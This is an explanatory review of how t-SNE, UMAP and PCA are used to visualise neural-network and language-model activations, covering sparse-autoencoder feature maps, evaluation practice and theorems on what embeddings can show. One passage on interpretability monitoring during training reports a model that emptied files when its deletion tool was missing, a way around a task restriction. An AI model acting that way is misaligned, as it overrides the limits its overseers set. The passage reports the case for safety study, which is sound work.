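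In a vision transformer with 96.0 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, homogeneity stayed near 0.05 through the early layers, then rose to 0.23 in the tenth of the 12 layers, 0.77 in the eleventh and 0.87 in the twelfth. Ten samples of 200 test images each gave between 18 and 52 groups in the last layer, but all gave nine or ten once the smallest groups were removed. Athreya and Rosen also report that the classes merged earlier in a ResNet-50 with 89.5 per cent accuracy, and conclude that HOLE captures differences in quality between architectures.

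A comparison of two networks that differ in architecture, training data and accuracy is weak support for that conclusion. Athreya and Rosen provide some further evidence in measurements they made mainly to time the program. Across six transformers, all tested on 1,000 images, the most accurate ones tended to have fewer groups. But two with almost the same accuracy, 97.0 and 97.1 per cent, had 200 and 66 groups. One ViT-Base network had 260 groups and another, fine-tuned by a different recipe, had 37. The number of groups also depends heavily on training, so a designer could not use it to tell which architecture is better.

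The measures responded more consistently when one network received damaged images. Under the strongest random noise, accuracy fell from 95.8 to 68.3 per cent and the average share of a class in its largest group fell from 0.87 to 0.37, but purity hardly changed, because the classes had split into fragments without mixing. Athreya and Rosen also stored the transformer's weights at lower precision, which reduced accuracy by two percentage points and homogeneity in the last layer from 0.85 to 0.80. They suggest that these measures could help choose a compression method or a layer to reuse, but they tested neither use. A change in grouping that leaves accuracy intact may also be harmless.

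*TopoAlign* (Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) returns to a shared layout. It summarises each network's activations as a graph in which each node is a cluster of inputs and lines join clusters that overlap. It then adds lines between the two networks' graphs wherever nodes share inputs, and lays out both graphs together so that matching regions end up in similar positions. One example compares BERT, a language model, after two and six epochs of fine-tuning. The tool shows which clusters persist, split or merge, and early feedback from experts was favourable. As with the other methods, a designer cannot tell from a split cluster which version to keep.

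### Does visible separation predict accuracy?

Choosing a design from a picture makes sense only if the picture predicts performance. In *Projections as Visual Aids for Classification System Design*, Rauber, Falcão and Telea (2017) tested this with t-SNE on four data sets. They embedded input features, such as measurements of colour and texture, rather than hidden activations. They trained three kinds of classifier on the same features: $k$-nearest neighbours (KNN), which copies the majority label of the closest training examples; a support vector machine (SVM), which fits a boundary between classes; and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. They held out a third of each data set for testing.

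| Test data | Neighbourhood hit (%) | KNN accuracy (%) | SVM accuracy (%) | Random forest accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madelon (artificial), 500 features | 51.0 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 66.2 |
| Madelon, best 20 features | 74.2 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 88.9 |
| Skin lesions, 369 features | 62.4 | 73.7 | 77.7 | 76.5 |
| Skin lesions, best 20 features | 62.6 | 77.7 | 74.9 | – |
| Corel photographs, 150 features | 82.7 | – | – | 91.8 |
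| Parasites, all objects | 68.5 | 82.3 | 92.7 | – |
| Parasites, impurities removed | 82.3 | 89.5 | 94.6 | – |

The prediction worked for Madelon and the Corel photographs. Most misclassified photographs also lay in a region where the training projection had shown several classes mixed. The prediction partly failed for the parasites. Impurities were spread over almost the whole projection, yet the SVM classified 92.7 per cent of the objects correctly, slightly better than the best result on the well-separated Corel photographs. KNN's results matched the projection more closely, as expected of a classifier that relies on distances.

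The researchers also constructed a case in which t-SNE fails completely. They placed two classes on parallel planes in ten dimensions, with a gap much smaller than the usual distance between neighbours on the same plane. If neighbours are 1 unit apart and the gap is 0.1, crossing the gap increases a distance of 1 to only 1.005, so t-SNE mixes the classes. A linear SVM separated them perfectly, while KNN reached 51 per cent accuracy and the random forest 55. A neural network's output layer is also linear, so it can use a similarly narrow gap in the last hidden layer to separate classes. Good separation in a projection is therefore better evidence of high accuracy than poor separation is of low accuracy, as with the hidden activations that Rauber, Fadel and colleagues plotted.

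Rauber, Falcão and Telea changed their designs after looking at maps of the features, which place correlated features close together. They used these maps to reduce the skin-lesion features from 369 to 58, and to select 26 of the 150 Corel features for telling buses and dinosaurs from everything else. On Madelon, the large gain came from 20 features that an automatic scoring method chose using the labels, not from a map. The researchers then mapped those 20 and removed one that lay apart from the rest.

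| Change | KNN (%) | SVM (%) | Random forest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madelon, 20 to 19 features | 88.6 → 88.9 | 86.7 → 89.2 | 88.9 → 88.9 |
| Skin lesions, 369 to 58 features | 73.7 → 73.3 | 77.7 → 76.1 | 76.5 → 77.3 |
| Corel, 150 to 26 features | 98.2 → 98.5 | 98.5 → 98.8 | 98.8 → 98.8 |

The main benefit was similar accuracy from far fewer measurements. On the skin lesions, accuracy changed by one to four images out of about 250. The SVM's gain on Madelon was larger, at 17 of 668 test examples, but the removed feature had the lowest relevance score of the 20, so ranking the features by relevance would also have identified it for removal.

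## Embeddings of language-model activations

Rauber, Falcão and Telea could check their pictures against a classifier's accuracy because every example had one list of features and one correct class. A language model instead processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has its own activation vectors. At every position the model outputs a probability for each of tens of thousands of possible next tokens, so there is no short list of classes to colour the points by.

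### One vector per token, layer and component

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer carries a running vector for each token, the residual stream, through a stack of blocks. Each block has two components that add to this vector. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small fully connected network, processes each token's vector separately. If $r$ is the residual stream at one token, a block computes

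$$r' = r + \text{attention}(\text{norm}(r)),\qquad r'' = r' + \text{MLP}(\text{norm}(r'))$$

where "norm" rescales a vector to a standard size and attention also reads the vectors of earlier tokens.

An evaluator must choose which of these vectors to embed. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, recorded six per block: the two rescaled inputs, the two outputs, and the residual stream after each addition. One of their models, LLaMa-7B, has 32 blocks, so 64 passages of 2,048 tokens produce about 25 million vectors of 4,096 numbers each, whereas Rauber, Fadel and colleagues usually embedded 2,000 images at a time.

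Researchers colour the points by another known property of each token or text instead of by class. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) applied PCA, t-SNE and UMAP to a model's activations on versions of one data set in different languages. With all three methods, the points clustered by language in the early and late layers and mixed in the middle ones. The paper suggests that the middle layers encode meaning in a more universal form. The mixing alone is weak evidence for this, because the activations could still differ by language along a direction that a two-dimensional plot leaves out.

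Researchers can also colour the points by the model's own output. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) applied UMAP to the final-layer vectors of three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. It coloured each vector by the prediction's uncertainty or by the vector's margin, a measure of its distance from a boundary where a different token would become the most likely. Vectors with large margins formed tight clusters, and those with small margins lay between them. The output probabilities would also reveal which predictions were near-ties, as with Pardo and colleagues' classifier.

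When a language model has a narrow task, its activations can again be labeled by class. *DeformAr* (2025) evaluates models that pick out names in a text. It uses UMAP to plot the last hidden layer before and after fine-tuning, but computes silhouette scores on the original activation vectors, once with the true labels and once with the model's predicted labels. A higher score for the predicted labels would suggest that the errors match the grouping of the activations and so arise before the output layer.

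### Attention and MLP outputs in two models

Ning and colleagues ran GPT-2 and LLaMa-7B, both small and old by the standards of 2026, on books written before 1919. They used 128 passages of 1,024 tokens for GPT-2 and 64 passages of 2,048 tokens for LLaMa. It is unclear which size of GPT-2 they used. The paper names GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters and 36 blocks, but describes a model with 12 blocks, like the smallest GPT-2.

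The main comparison used the outputs of attention and of the MLP before they join the residual stream. These outputs came from seven of GPT-2's blocks and 22 of LLaMa's, all from the middle of each model, and the paper describes the cut-offs as somewhat arbitrary. PCA first reduced LLaMa's vectors from 4,096 dimensions to 512 to save memory.

They then made two kinds of plot. First, they fitted PCA to all the vectors but plotted only averages over the passages, so each point stands for one component at one position. Second, they fitted UMAP to 100,000 random individual vectors and used the result to place 500,000 others. UMAP has no explicit encoder, but its software can place new points approximately by starting each one near its closest neighbours among the fitted points. Ning and colleagues measured closeness by cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors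 and ignores their lengths. They chose it because many researchers think language models represent concepts as directions in activation space.

The attention outputs and MLP outputs occupied different regions in both models and with both methods. Ning and colleagues knew of no earlier report of this pattern.

The PCA plots are weaker evidence of separation than they look because they show averages rather than individual vectors. If passages vary independently, averaging over 64 passages shrinks the random variation by a factor of 8, and averaging over 128 shrinks it by a factor of about 11. Two clouds of individual vectors could therefore overlap heavily and still have well-separated averages. The UMAP plots show individual vectors, but UMAP tends to tighten clusters. Training a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of full vector would have measured their separation directly, but the paper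 reports no such test.

The finding also has limited practical value, because an evaluator already knows which component produced each vector. Attention and the MLP have separate weights, so their outputs should differ somewhat, and a comparison with an untrained copy of each model would show how much of the difference comes from the architecture alone. Ning and colleagues do not link the separation to the models' predictions or to any fault.

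### Very long vectors at the first position

In both models, the vectors at the first position of a passage were far longer than those at any other position. LLaMa's inputs always begin with a special start token, but the effect is not specific to that token. When Ning and colleagues tried every token in LLaMa's vocabulary in the first position, the vast majority produced very long vectors. The effect appears after the first few blocks and fades in the last ones. Earlier researchers had described it and suggested that these vectors act partly as a constant term in the model's calculations.

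One such vector can ruin a PCA plot. If one vector in a passage of 1,024 tokens is 100 times as long as each of the others, its squared length is 10,000 times as large and makes up about 91 per cent of the total. The first PCA direction will point almost straight at it, and the other 1,023 tokens will shrink to a small blob. Ning and colleagues therefore left out the first position or rescaled every vector to length 1. Rescaling also helped in plots of the whole model, because vectors grow longer from layer to layer and the late layers would otherwise dominate. UMAP with cosine distance does not have this problem.

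Ning and colleagues rescaled the vectors, averaged them over passages and layers, and used PCA to look for traces of a token's position. They avoided UMAP here because it does not preserve geometric shapes. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token embedding. Its positions formed a helix visible in every pair of the first six principal components, in line with earlier work. LLaMa encodes position by rotating vectors inside its attention layers. Its early positions formed a long tail leading into a dense cloud, but only in the first few principal components. The researchers could not tell whether the tail came from the position encoding or from later tokens having more text to draw on.

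### Stray points in repeated UMAP runs

After a reviewer asked about UMAP's stability, Ning and colleagues repeated their runs with different random choices. The separation between attention and MLP outputs appeared every time. The GPT-2 plots barely changed, but some LLaMa plots had a few stray points so far out that they squeezed the rest into a small area. Of six LLaMa runs they published, three had no such points, two were moderately squeezed and one severely.

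They traced the stray points of one run by hand in the first 15 of the 64 passages. Only two passages contained any. One had a single stray point among its 90,068 vectors, the MLP output of block 20 at a full stop in a cookery book. The other had 137, all from the attention component of block 19, and 134 of them were at vertical bars, though other vertical bars in the text had no stray points.

The full stop and the bars nearly overlapped in the picture. Yet the cosine similarity between the full stop's vector and that of one of the bars was only about 0.08, so the two vectors were almost at right angles. Among the bars, the similarity was around 0.9. A viewer would have mistaken two unrelated groups of odd tokens for one.

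Fitting UMAP to more data made the problem worse. Many runs fitted to 100,000 vectors had no stray points, but almost every run fitted to 500,000 had extreme ones. Ning and colleagues ruled out vectors of nearly zero length, whose directions would be meaningless, and spent a day adjusting the settings without eliminating the problem. They suspect that a few of the 5.8 million vectors cause it whenever the fitting sample includes any of them. About 40 such vectors would be consistent with these results, because a random sample of 100,000 would miss all of them about half the time, and a sample of 500,000 only about 3 per cent of the time. Nobody has identified these vectors, so this remains a guess.

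### What UMAP added to PCA

PCA had already shown the separation, without requiring a choice of seed or producing stray points. The UMAP plots also showed individual vectors, though a PCA plot of a random sample could have done the same. Through the UMAP plots, Ning and colleagues accidentally found the odd vectors at vertical bars, but they did not investigate whether these vectors affect LLaMa's predictions.

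*The Shape of Addition* (2026) makes a better case for a non-linear method. It embedded a language model's residual stream during arithmetic. The first two PCA components captured only 18 per cent of the variance, and the plot showed broad clusters by digit. Within these clusters, UMAP and t-SNE both showed finer strands, which the paper links to carrying. UMAP scored 0.9953 and t-SNE 0.9907 on trustworthiness, which is 1 when every point's neighbours in the plot are also its neighbours in activation space, and falls as the plot adds false neighbours.

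The paper interprets PCA's failure to separate the strands as a sign that the structure is non-linear. This does not follow, because the plot left out 82 per cent of the variance and a later component might separate them. The agreement between UMAP and t-SNE suggests that the result does not depend on the choice between them, but the two methods have similar objectives and can make similar mistakes. Trustworthiness measures false neighbours, but not whether the plot has split a continuous group.

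Trustworthiness can also help in choosing the settings, and is a better basis for the choice than the embedding's appearance. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) tried 3 to 12 neighbours for each layer of three models and kept the UMAP embedding with the highest trustworthiness. Positive, neutral and negative emotions formed fairly coherent groups, as they had with classical MDS, a linear relative of metric MDS.

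### Maps of sparse-autoencoder features

Pardo and colleagues' autoencoder squeezed 2,400 activations into two numbers. A sparse autoencoder goes in the opposite direction, turning an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, called features, of which nearly all are zero for any one token. Its decoder rebuilds the activation vector $x$ as a weighted sum:

$$\hat x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

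Here $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$, $d_i$ is that feature's direction in activation space, and $b$ is a constant vector. Training minimises

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The second term penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to reconstruct each vector from only a few of them. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one recognisable concept, which individual units rarely do.

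*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied this technique to a middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, using autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and each autoencoder reproduced at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. In the largest autoencoder, about 65 per cent of the features were "dead", meaning never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

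UMAP then lets researchers browse the features on a map. Each point is the direction $d_i$ of one feature, so the map resembles Rauber and colleagues' maps of units more than their maps of images. Features for Alcatraz and other places in San Francisco are near the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and features for tourist attractions in other countries are further still. A single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest autoencoder corresponds to two features in the middle one and 11 in the largest.

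The researchers measured closeness by cosine similarity between the full directions, so these relationships do not depend on UMAP. The map can also omit concepts that the model has learned. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60 per cent of them.

Templeton and colleagues tested what features do by intervening on them, which does not require a map. One feature was active on many kinds of programming error, such as a misspelled variable or a division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Setting it to a high value on correct code made the model produce a false error message. Setting it to a strongly negative value on faulty code made the model give the output that the code would have produced without the bug.

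*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses UMAP in the same way for models that detect suicidal thoughts in text. It compares maps of features from models trained on different data sets to see how additional training data changed the risk-related features. It describes the maps as exploratory and qualitative. The comparison is again difficult because the maps' axes are unrelated, and each model may also have a different set of features.

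### A curve found with PCA and tested by intervention

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped at a fixed width. The model's input is tokens rather than characters, so it has to compute how many characters the current line contains, how long the lines are and whether the next word will fit.

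The researchers rewrapped ordinary prose to line widths from 15 to 150 characters. For each number of characters since the last line break, they averaged the residual stream after an early layer, which gave 150 average vectors. Six principal components explained 95 per cent of the variance among these vectors. In the first three components, the vectors lay in order of character count along a curve like a helix.

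PCA found this curve only after the researchers averaged the activations by character count, a label they supplied. Averaging removed most of the variation due to the words themselves. The researchers knew what to average because a close relative of a sparse autoencoder had given them ten features, each active over a range of counts, with neighbouring ranges overlapping. Their first attempt, without these features, had gone badly because they did not know which quantities to look for. A linear regression would also have misled them, because it predicted the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985 even though the model represents the count along a curve.

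They tested the curve in two ways. Removing the leading components from the activations greatly increased the model's error when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. They compared this with removing random directions. In the second test, they changed the count at the end of one prompt. The line already had 42 characters out of 50, and the next word, "aluminum", would not fit. If $\mu_c$ is the average vector for count $c$, they replaced the activation $a$ with

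$$a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether the model started a new line.

The curve is useful to the model because its attention components can rotate it. One component rotates the curve for the current character count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. This component therefore responds when the line is nearly full. Others do the same with different offsets, and together they estimate the number of characters left. In the model's late layers, this number and the length of the next word vary in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit on the line from words that don't. A boundary found with PCA on average vectors predicted line breaks in real text with an AUROC of 0.91.

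This understanding also helped the researchers find a fault in the model. Some of the attention components that attend to the previous line break also respond to "@@", which marks sections in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt, without changing the line length, stopped the model from predicting the line break correctly. The researchers then tried 180 two-character sequences. Most had a moderate effect, and a line break usually remained the top prediction, but a few, mostly related to code, badly disrupted the prediction. Sequences that diverted more attention from the previous line break tended to be more disruptive.

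Gurnee and colleagues' evidence comes more from these interventions than from the shape of the curve. They show that similar ripples arise whenever many vectors, each similar only to its neighbours, have to fit into a few dimensions. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues give a related warning in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, where random controls produced results similar to some published geometric patterns.

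Gurnee and colleagues call their result an existence proof more than a general recipe, and they ask for methods that find such curves automatically. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* partly meets this need by comparing hypotheses about a feature's shape. It found circles, lines and clusters in models that reason about time. A researcher still has to supply the labels and the candidate shapes.

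### Use in current evaluations

No release decision for a language model is known to have been based on a two-dimensional embedding of its activations. In papers from 2026 that diagnose errors, embeddings mostly accompany other measurements. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026), which studies models that reason in vectors instead of words, uses t-SNE, UMAP and PHATE only for visualization and computes every measurement on the original vectors.

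*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that take activations as input, to recognise when a model's answer is false. It also used PCA and t-SNE to plot the layer where the centres of true and false answers were farthest apart relative to their spread. For two models on one set of questions, the probes also worked best at this layer. In several other cases, the plotted layer was a very early one, where true and false answers overlapped heavily. An evaluator who chose a layer by this measure could easily have missed information that the probes found in other layers.

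AI companies publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release. In its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic lists five recurring tools for examining the model's internals:

- Sparse-autoencoder features.
- Vectors for emotions.
- Vectors for personality traits.
- Steering, which adds a vector to the activations to see how the behaviour changes.
- A model trained to describe activation vectors in words.

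In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used PCA to find variation to remove from emotion vectors. They made vectors for 171 emotions by averaging a model's activations on stories about each one and subtracting the average over all emotions. They then applied PCA to activations on emotionally neutral text, took the leading components that together explained half the variance, and removed them from the emotion vectors. They also plotted the vectors with UMAP, but tested their influence on the model by steering. Adding the "blissful" vector to the activations on descriptions of some activities made the model prefer those activities more, and adding "hostile" made it prefer them less.

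To debug training, Anthropic regularly sampled transcripts of Mythos Preview's training and flagged those in which features for concepts such as deception or unsafe behaviour were unusually active. Another Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and people reviewed the most worrying ones. In one case, the task required deleting files, but a bug in the training set-up had left out the tool for doing so. The model emptied the files instead, and a feature for guilt and shame became active. The concern was that rewarding this solution could teach the model to ignore restrictions. Anthropic says it sometimes corrected problems found this way.

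Anthropic found it hard to trace how training changed a model's behaviour to particular features, partly because a feature's effect often changed during training. In some cases, searching the training data for key phrases from the unwanted behaviour was more informative. Strengthening a feature for unsafe code could also make the model refuse to act unsafely, so a feature's name doesn't reliably predict its effect.

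Developers mostly cite tests of behaviour and ability when judging whether a model is safe to release. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk from automated AI research as low because the model is still much less capable than the company's own researchers and engineers, and cites consistent results from outside testers at METR. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model that the company had already assessed.

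## What mathematics says about reading an embedding

A reader of an embedding has to infer from the picture how the activation vectors are arranged. Since 2017, several researchers have proved theorems about which of these inferences are safe, mostly for t-SNE. The theorems hold for points from any source, including activation vectors.

### Well-separated clusters stay visible

The first guarantees concern the opening phase of a t-SNE run, called early exaggeration. For the first few hundred steps, standard programs multiply every affinity $p_{ij}$ by a constant $\alpha$, usually 12. This strengthens the attraction between similar points, which gather into tight groups that can still move around.

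Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, worked out how tight the groups become. They treat $m$ points as a cluster if any two of them have an affinity of at least $1/(10nm)$, which is a tenth of what they would have if each point divided its affinity equally among the $m$ points. If the starting cloud is small, and $\alpha$ and the step size $h$ suit the number of points $n$, the cluster's diameter in the picture shrinks exponentially until it is at most

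$$c\,h\Big(\alpha\sum_{j\,\text{in other clusters}}p_{ij}+\frac1n\Big)$$

where $c$ is a constant. The sum is the affinity of a point $i$ to points outside its cluster, so better-separated clusters shrink further. The usual settings meet the conditions up to roughly 20,000 points, and beyond that the contraction slows down.

Two clusters could still shrink onto the same spot. Linderman and Steinerberger considered this extremely unlikely with a random start, but did not prove it. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, ruled it out by following the centres of the clusters as well as their sizes. They call a cluster visible if any two of its points are at most half as far apart in the picture as either is from any point outside. They proved that t-SNE with early exaggeration very probably makes every cluster visible if no cluster is too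 small and the data meet two conditions:

- Each cluster has a typical squared distance $b$. No two of its points have a squared distance below $b/(1+\gamma)$, and every point has at least 51 per cent of its cluster within $b$.
- Points in different clusters have a squared distance of at least $1+\gamma\log n$ times the larger of the two values of $b$.

With $\gamma = 0.1$ and 10,000 points, squared distances have to be at least $0.91b$ within a cluster and at least $1.92b$ between clusters.

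The theorem also covers clusters that a linear method would merge. In a round Gaussian cluster in $d$ dimensions, a typical point is about $\sqrt d$ from the centre. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, t-SNE needs the centres of two such clusters to be only $d^{1/4}$ apart. In 10,000 dimensions, these distances are 100 and 10. When Arora and colleagues embedded ten Gaussian clusters whose centres were half a radius apart, t-SNE separated them and PCA merged them into one cloud.

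*Theoretical Foundations of t-SNE for Visualizing High-Dimensional Clustered Data* (Cai and Ma, 2022) proves that for large data sets, early exaggeration in t-SNE is equivalent to a standard computation in spectral clustering. Linderman and Steinerberger had already noticed the resemblance and warned against using the two methods to confirm each other. If both find the same clusters, the second result adds much less evidence than an independent method would.

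The guarantees do not fully cover ordinary use of t-SNE, for two reasons. First, their conditions are demanding. Bergam and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Yang, Chen and Corander of real data sets that have clear clusters but fail the conditions, and that t-SNE does not display well. Second, the theorems describe the picture at the end of early exaggeration, mostly with an $\alpha$ that grows in proportion to $n$. In experiments reported in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, Li and Mossel (2026) found that the remaining steps change the picture considerably, so a guarantee for that stage need not hold for the final plot. On handwritten digits, however, Linderman and Steinerberger found that early exaggeration did nearly all the clustering and the later steps mainly rearranged the clusters.

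These guarantees let us predict features of a plot from the structure of the data, but someone reading a plot needs to infer how the activation vectors are arranged from the visible clusters.

### Different data, identical pictures

Bergam and colleagues proved that how strongly data are clustered cannot be determined from a t-SNE picture. For any data set divided into clusters of at least two points, and any fraction $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, there is an "impostor" data set that has the same t-SNE pictures at every perplexity but a silhouette score $\epsilon$ times the original. Even a picture with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can come from data with a score arbitrarily close to 0.

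The cause is easy to see in the formula for the affinities. Let $D_{ij}$ be the squared distance between points $i$ and $j$, and add the same constant $C$ to all of these squared distances. Then

$$\frac{e^{-(D_{ij}+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-(D_{ik}+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}
=\frac{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\;e^{-D_{ij}/2\sigma_i^2}}{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\,\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-D_{ik}/2\sigma_i^2}}
=p_{j|i}$$

The factor containing $C$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The search for the width $\sigma_i$ depends only on the affinities, so it ends at the same value as before. The rest of t-SNE also uses only the affinities, so two runs with the same starting positions produce the same picture.

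Suppose four points form two pairs, with a squared distance of 1 within each pair and 9 between the pairs. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance has the following effect, with affinities computed for a width of 1.

| | Original | After adding 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within a pair | 1 | 1,001 |
| Squared distance between pairs | 9 | 1,009 |
| Distance within a pair | 1 | 31.64 |
| Distance between pairs | 3 | 31.76 |
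| Affinity to the other point of the pair | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| Affinity to each remaining point | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Silhouette score | 0.667 | 0.004 |

In the original data, $e^{-1/2}=0.607$ and $e^{-9/2}=0.011$, so the affinity within a pair is $0.607/(0.607+2\times0.011)=0.965$. The addition multiplies all three terms by $e^{-500}$, which cancels, so the affinity stays the same. The silhouette score uses the distances directly and falls from $(3-1)/3=0.667$ to $(31.76-31.64)/31.76=0.004$.

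Such an addition is always geometrically possible. If each of the four points moves $\sqrt{500}$, or about 22.4 units, along a new axis of its own, the squared distance between any two of them increases by $500+500=1000$.

Bergam and colleagues applied the construction to gene measurements from 2,638 blood cells. The pictures of the real and impostor data were practically indistinguishable, although the clusters in the impostor data were far less separated. Many researchers first reduce their data with PCA, as Zahavy and colleagues did with their game-playing agents, and the cancellation is then no longer exact. In tests on simulated data reduced with PCA, inputs with very different silhouette scores still produced similar pictures.

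Nearly identical data can also produce completely different pictures. In the shifted example, all squared distances are within 0.8 per cent of one another. Suppose the original pairs were $A$ with $B$ and $C$ with $D$. In a second data set that instead pairs $A$ with $C$ and $B$ with $D$, no squared distance differs from the original by more than 0.8 per cent, but the t-SNE picture shows the new pairs. Bergam and colleagues proved that, for any two pictures t-SNE can produce with the same number of points and perplexity, there are two data sets that produce them and whose squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage.

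They also made small changes to 200 equidistant points and obtained very different plots. Points in high-dimensional data are often nearly equidistant, so the result is relevant in practice. But the researchers chose the changes to produce particular plots, and the theorem does not imply that random measurement error would produce convincing clusters.

### Outliers move in and central points take over

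A separate theorem concerns points far from all the others. Let a straight strip separate one point from the rest of the data. The outlier number $\alpha$, unrelated to the exaggeration factor, is the greatest possible width of the strip divided by the diameter of the rest, or by 1 if that diameter is smaller. Bergam and colleagues proved that in every t-SNE picture at which the algorithm can come to rest,

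$$\alpha \le 3.266 + o(1)$$

where $o(1)$ stands for a term that vanishes as the number of points grows. The bound does not depend on how far out the point was in the data.

It arises because t-SNE treats distance differently in the data and in the picture. A point's affinities $p_{j|i}$ add up to 1 even if its nearest neighbour is extremely far away, so an outlier's total affinity to the other points is always at least $1/2n$. In the picture, its share of the similarities $q_{ij}$ would fall towards zero as it moved outwards. Beyond a certain distance, the attraction would exceed the repulsion and pull it back.

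In their experiments, the outlier number in t-SNE plots was rarely above 0.2. One data set had 5,050 financial records, including 50 fraudulent ones that were outliers by the strip criterion. PCA kept most of the fraudulent records separate, but t-SNE mixed them with the rest.

Points in the middle of the data have the opposite effect. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE displayed the clusters clearly. After they added a single point at the mean of the data, the clusters disappeared. The same happened with 5,000 points. In so many dimensions, the squared distance between two random points in a cluster is about twice the squared distance from either point to the cluster's centre. The added point was therefore the nearest neighbour of most of the others and received much of their affinity. The researchers also proved that, in an extreme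 case, adding one point can make a clustered data set (silhouette score 0.42) and an unclustered one (score 0) indistinguishable. But this proof requires a perplexity of 1, far below normal settings, so the experiments are better evidence.

They also tested 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. The language model RoBERTa turned each article into a vector of 1,024 numbers, so this test is the most like an embedding of activations. They made central points by averaging one of two cluster centres with ten random articles. Adding 220 of these points, about 10 per cent of the number of articles, halved the t-SNE picture's silhouette score, which was calculated for the original articles and their true topics, but adding 1,100 outliers, about 50 per cent, left the topic clusters intact.

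The central points were an attack designed to connect different topics. An evaluator could add similar points by accident, for instance by including each class's average activation vector in the embedding to label the plot. It would be safer to embed only the individual vectors and mark each class's average position afterwards.

Bergam and colleagues ran experiments on UMAP but proved no theorems about it. On the blood cells, UMAP's picture of the impostor data showed the same clusters in different positions. The match was close but not exact, which may be because UMAP's formula for link weights subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour. A constant added to every plain distance therefore cancels, but one added to every squared distance cancels only approximately. UMAP was also very unstable on nearly equidistant points. A single central point disturbed UMAP less than it disturbed t-SNE,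 though several could change the shapes of clusters considerably. UMAP tended to place outliers deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE placed them at the edges.

### Limits for any picture

The cancellation depends on t-SNE's formula, but some problems affect every method because they come from the small number of output dimensions. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, study the modest goal of keeping neighbours close and other points away. Given a graph that links neighbouring points, they look for a distance $r$ such that linked points are less than $r$ apart in the picture and all others are at least $\alpha r$ apart. With $\alpha = 1$, a viewer could recover the graph exactly.

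Two points are neighbours if they are less than $r$ apart. In a plane, a point can have at most five neighbours that are not neighbours of each other. If a point has six such neighbours in the original space, no flat picture can show all these relationships correctly. In high dimensions, a point can have thousands of them.

Snoeck and colleagues proved that for almost all graphs, the number of dimensions must grow roughly with $\log n$. The growth is nearly as fast when every point has the same small number of neighbours. They conclude that two- or three-dimensional plots must misrepresent some neighbourhoods.

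The exact bound is weaker than that conclusion for data sets of ordinary size. For a million points with ten neighbours each and $\alpha = 1$, the paper's formula gives a minimum of about 2.3 dimensions, and its definition of dimension counts a plane as 3. The bound rules out the plane only at tens of millions of points. The paper also gives a much stronger result for ordinary Euclidean space, where most graphs on 2,000 points need at least 133 dimensions. But in most of those graphs a typical point is a neighbour of about half the others, whereas t-SNE and UMAP use short neighbour lists.

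Even when the data has clear clusters, the number of dimensions still has to grow with $\log n$ unless nearly all points in a cluster are neighbours of each other. This is compatible with Arora and colleagues' guarantee, because a picture can show every point in the right cluster but with the wrong neighbours within it.

Li and Mossel produced an example of this. They took 1,000 random points from two opposite caps of a sphere in 20 dimensions and embedded them with t-SNE, which drew the caps as two separate clusters. When they coloured the points by another coordinate, the colours were thoroughly mixed within each cluster, so a point's position inside its cluster was almost meaningless.

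They also proved a limit on every possible map to the plane. For a million random points on a sphere of radius 1 in sufficiently many dimensions, this means that at least 99 per cent of the points in the picture have another point within 3 per cent of the picture's radius, although no two of the original points were closer than 0.2. The picture therefore cannot preserve distances, but the point drawn nearby may still be the true nearest neighbour.

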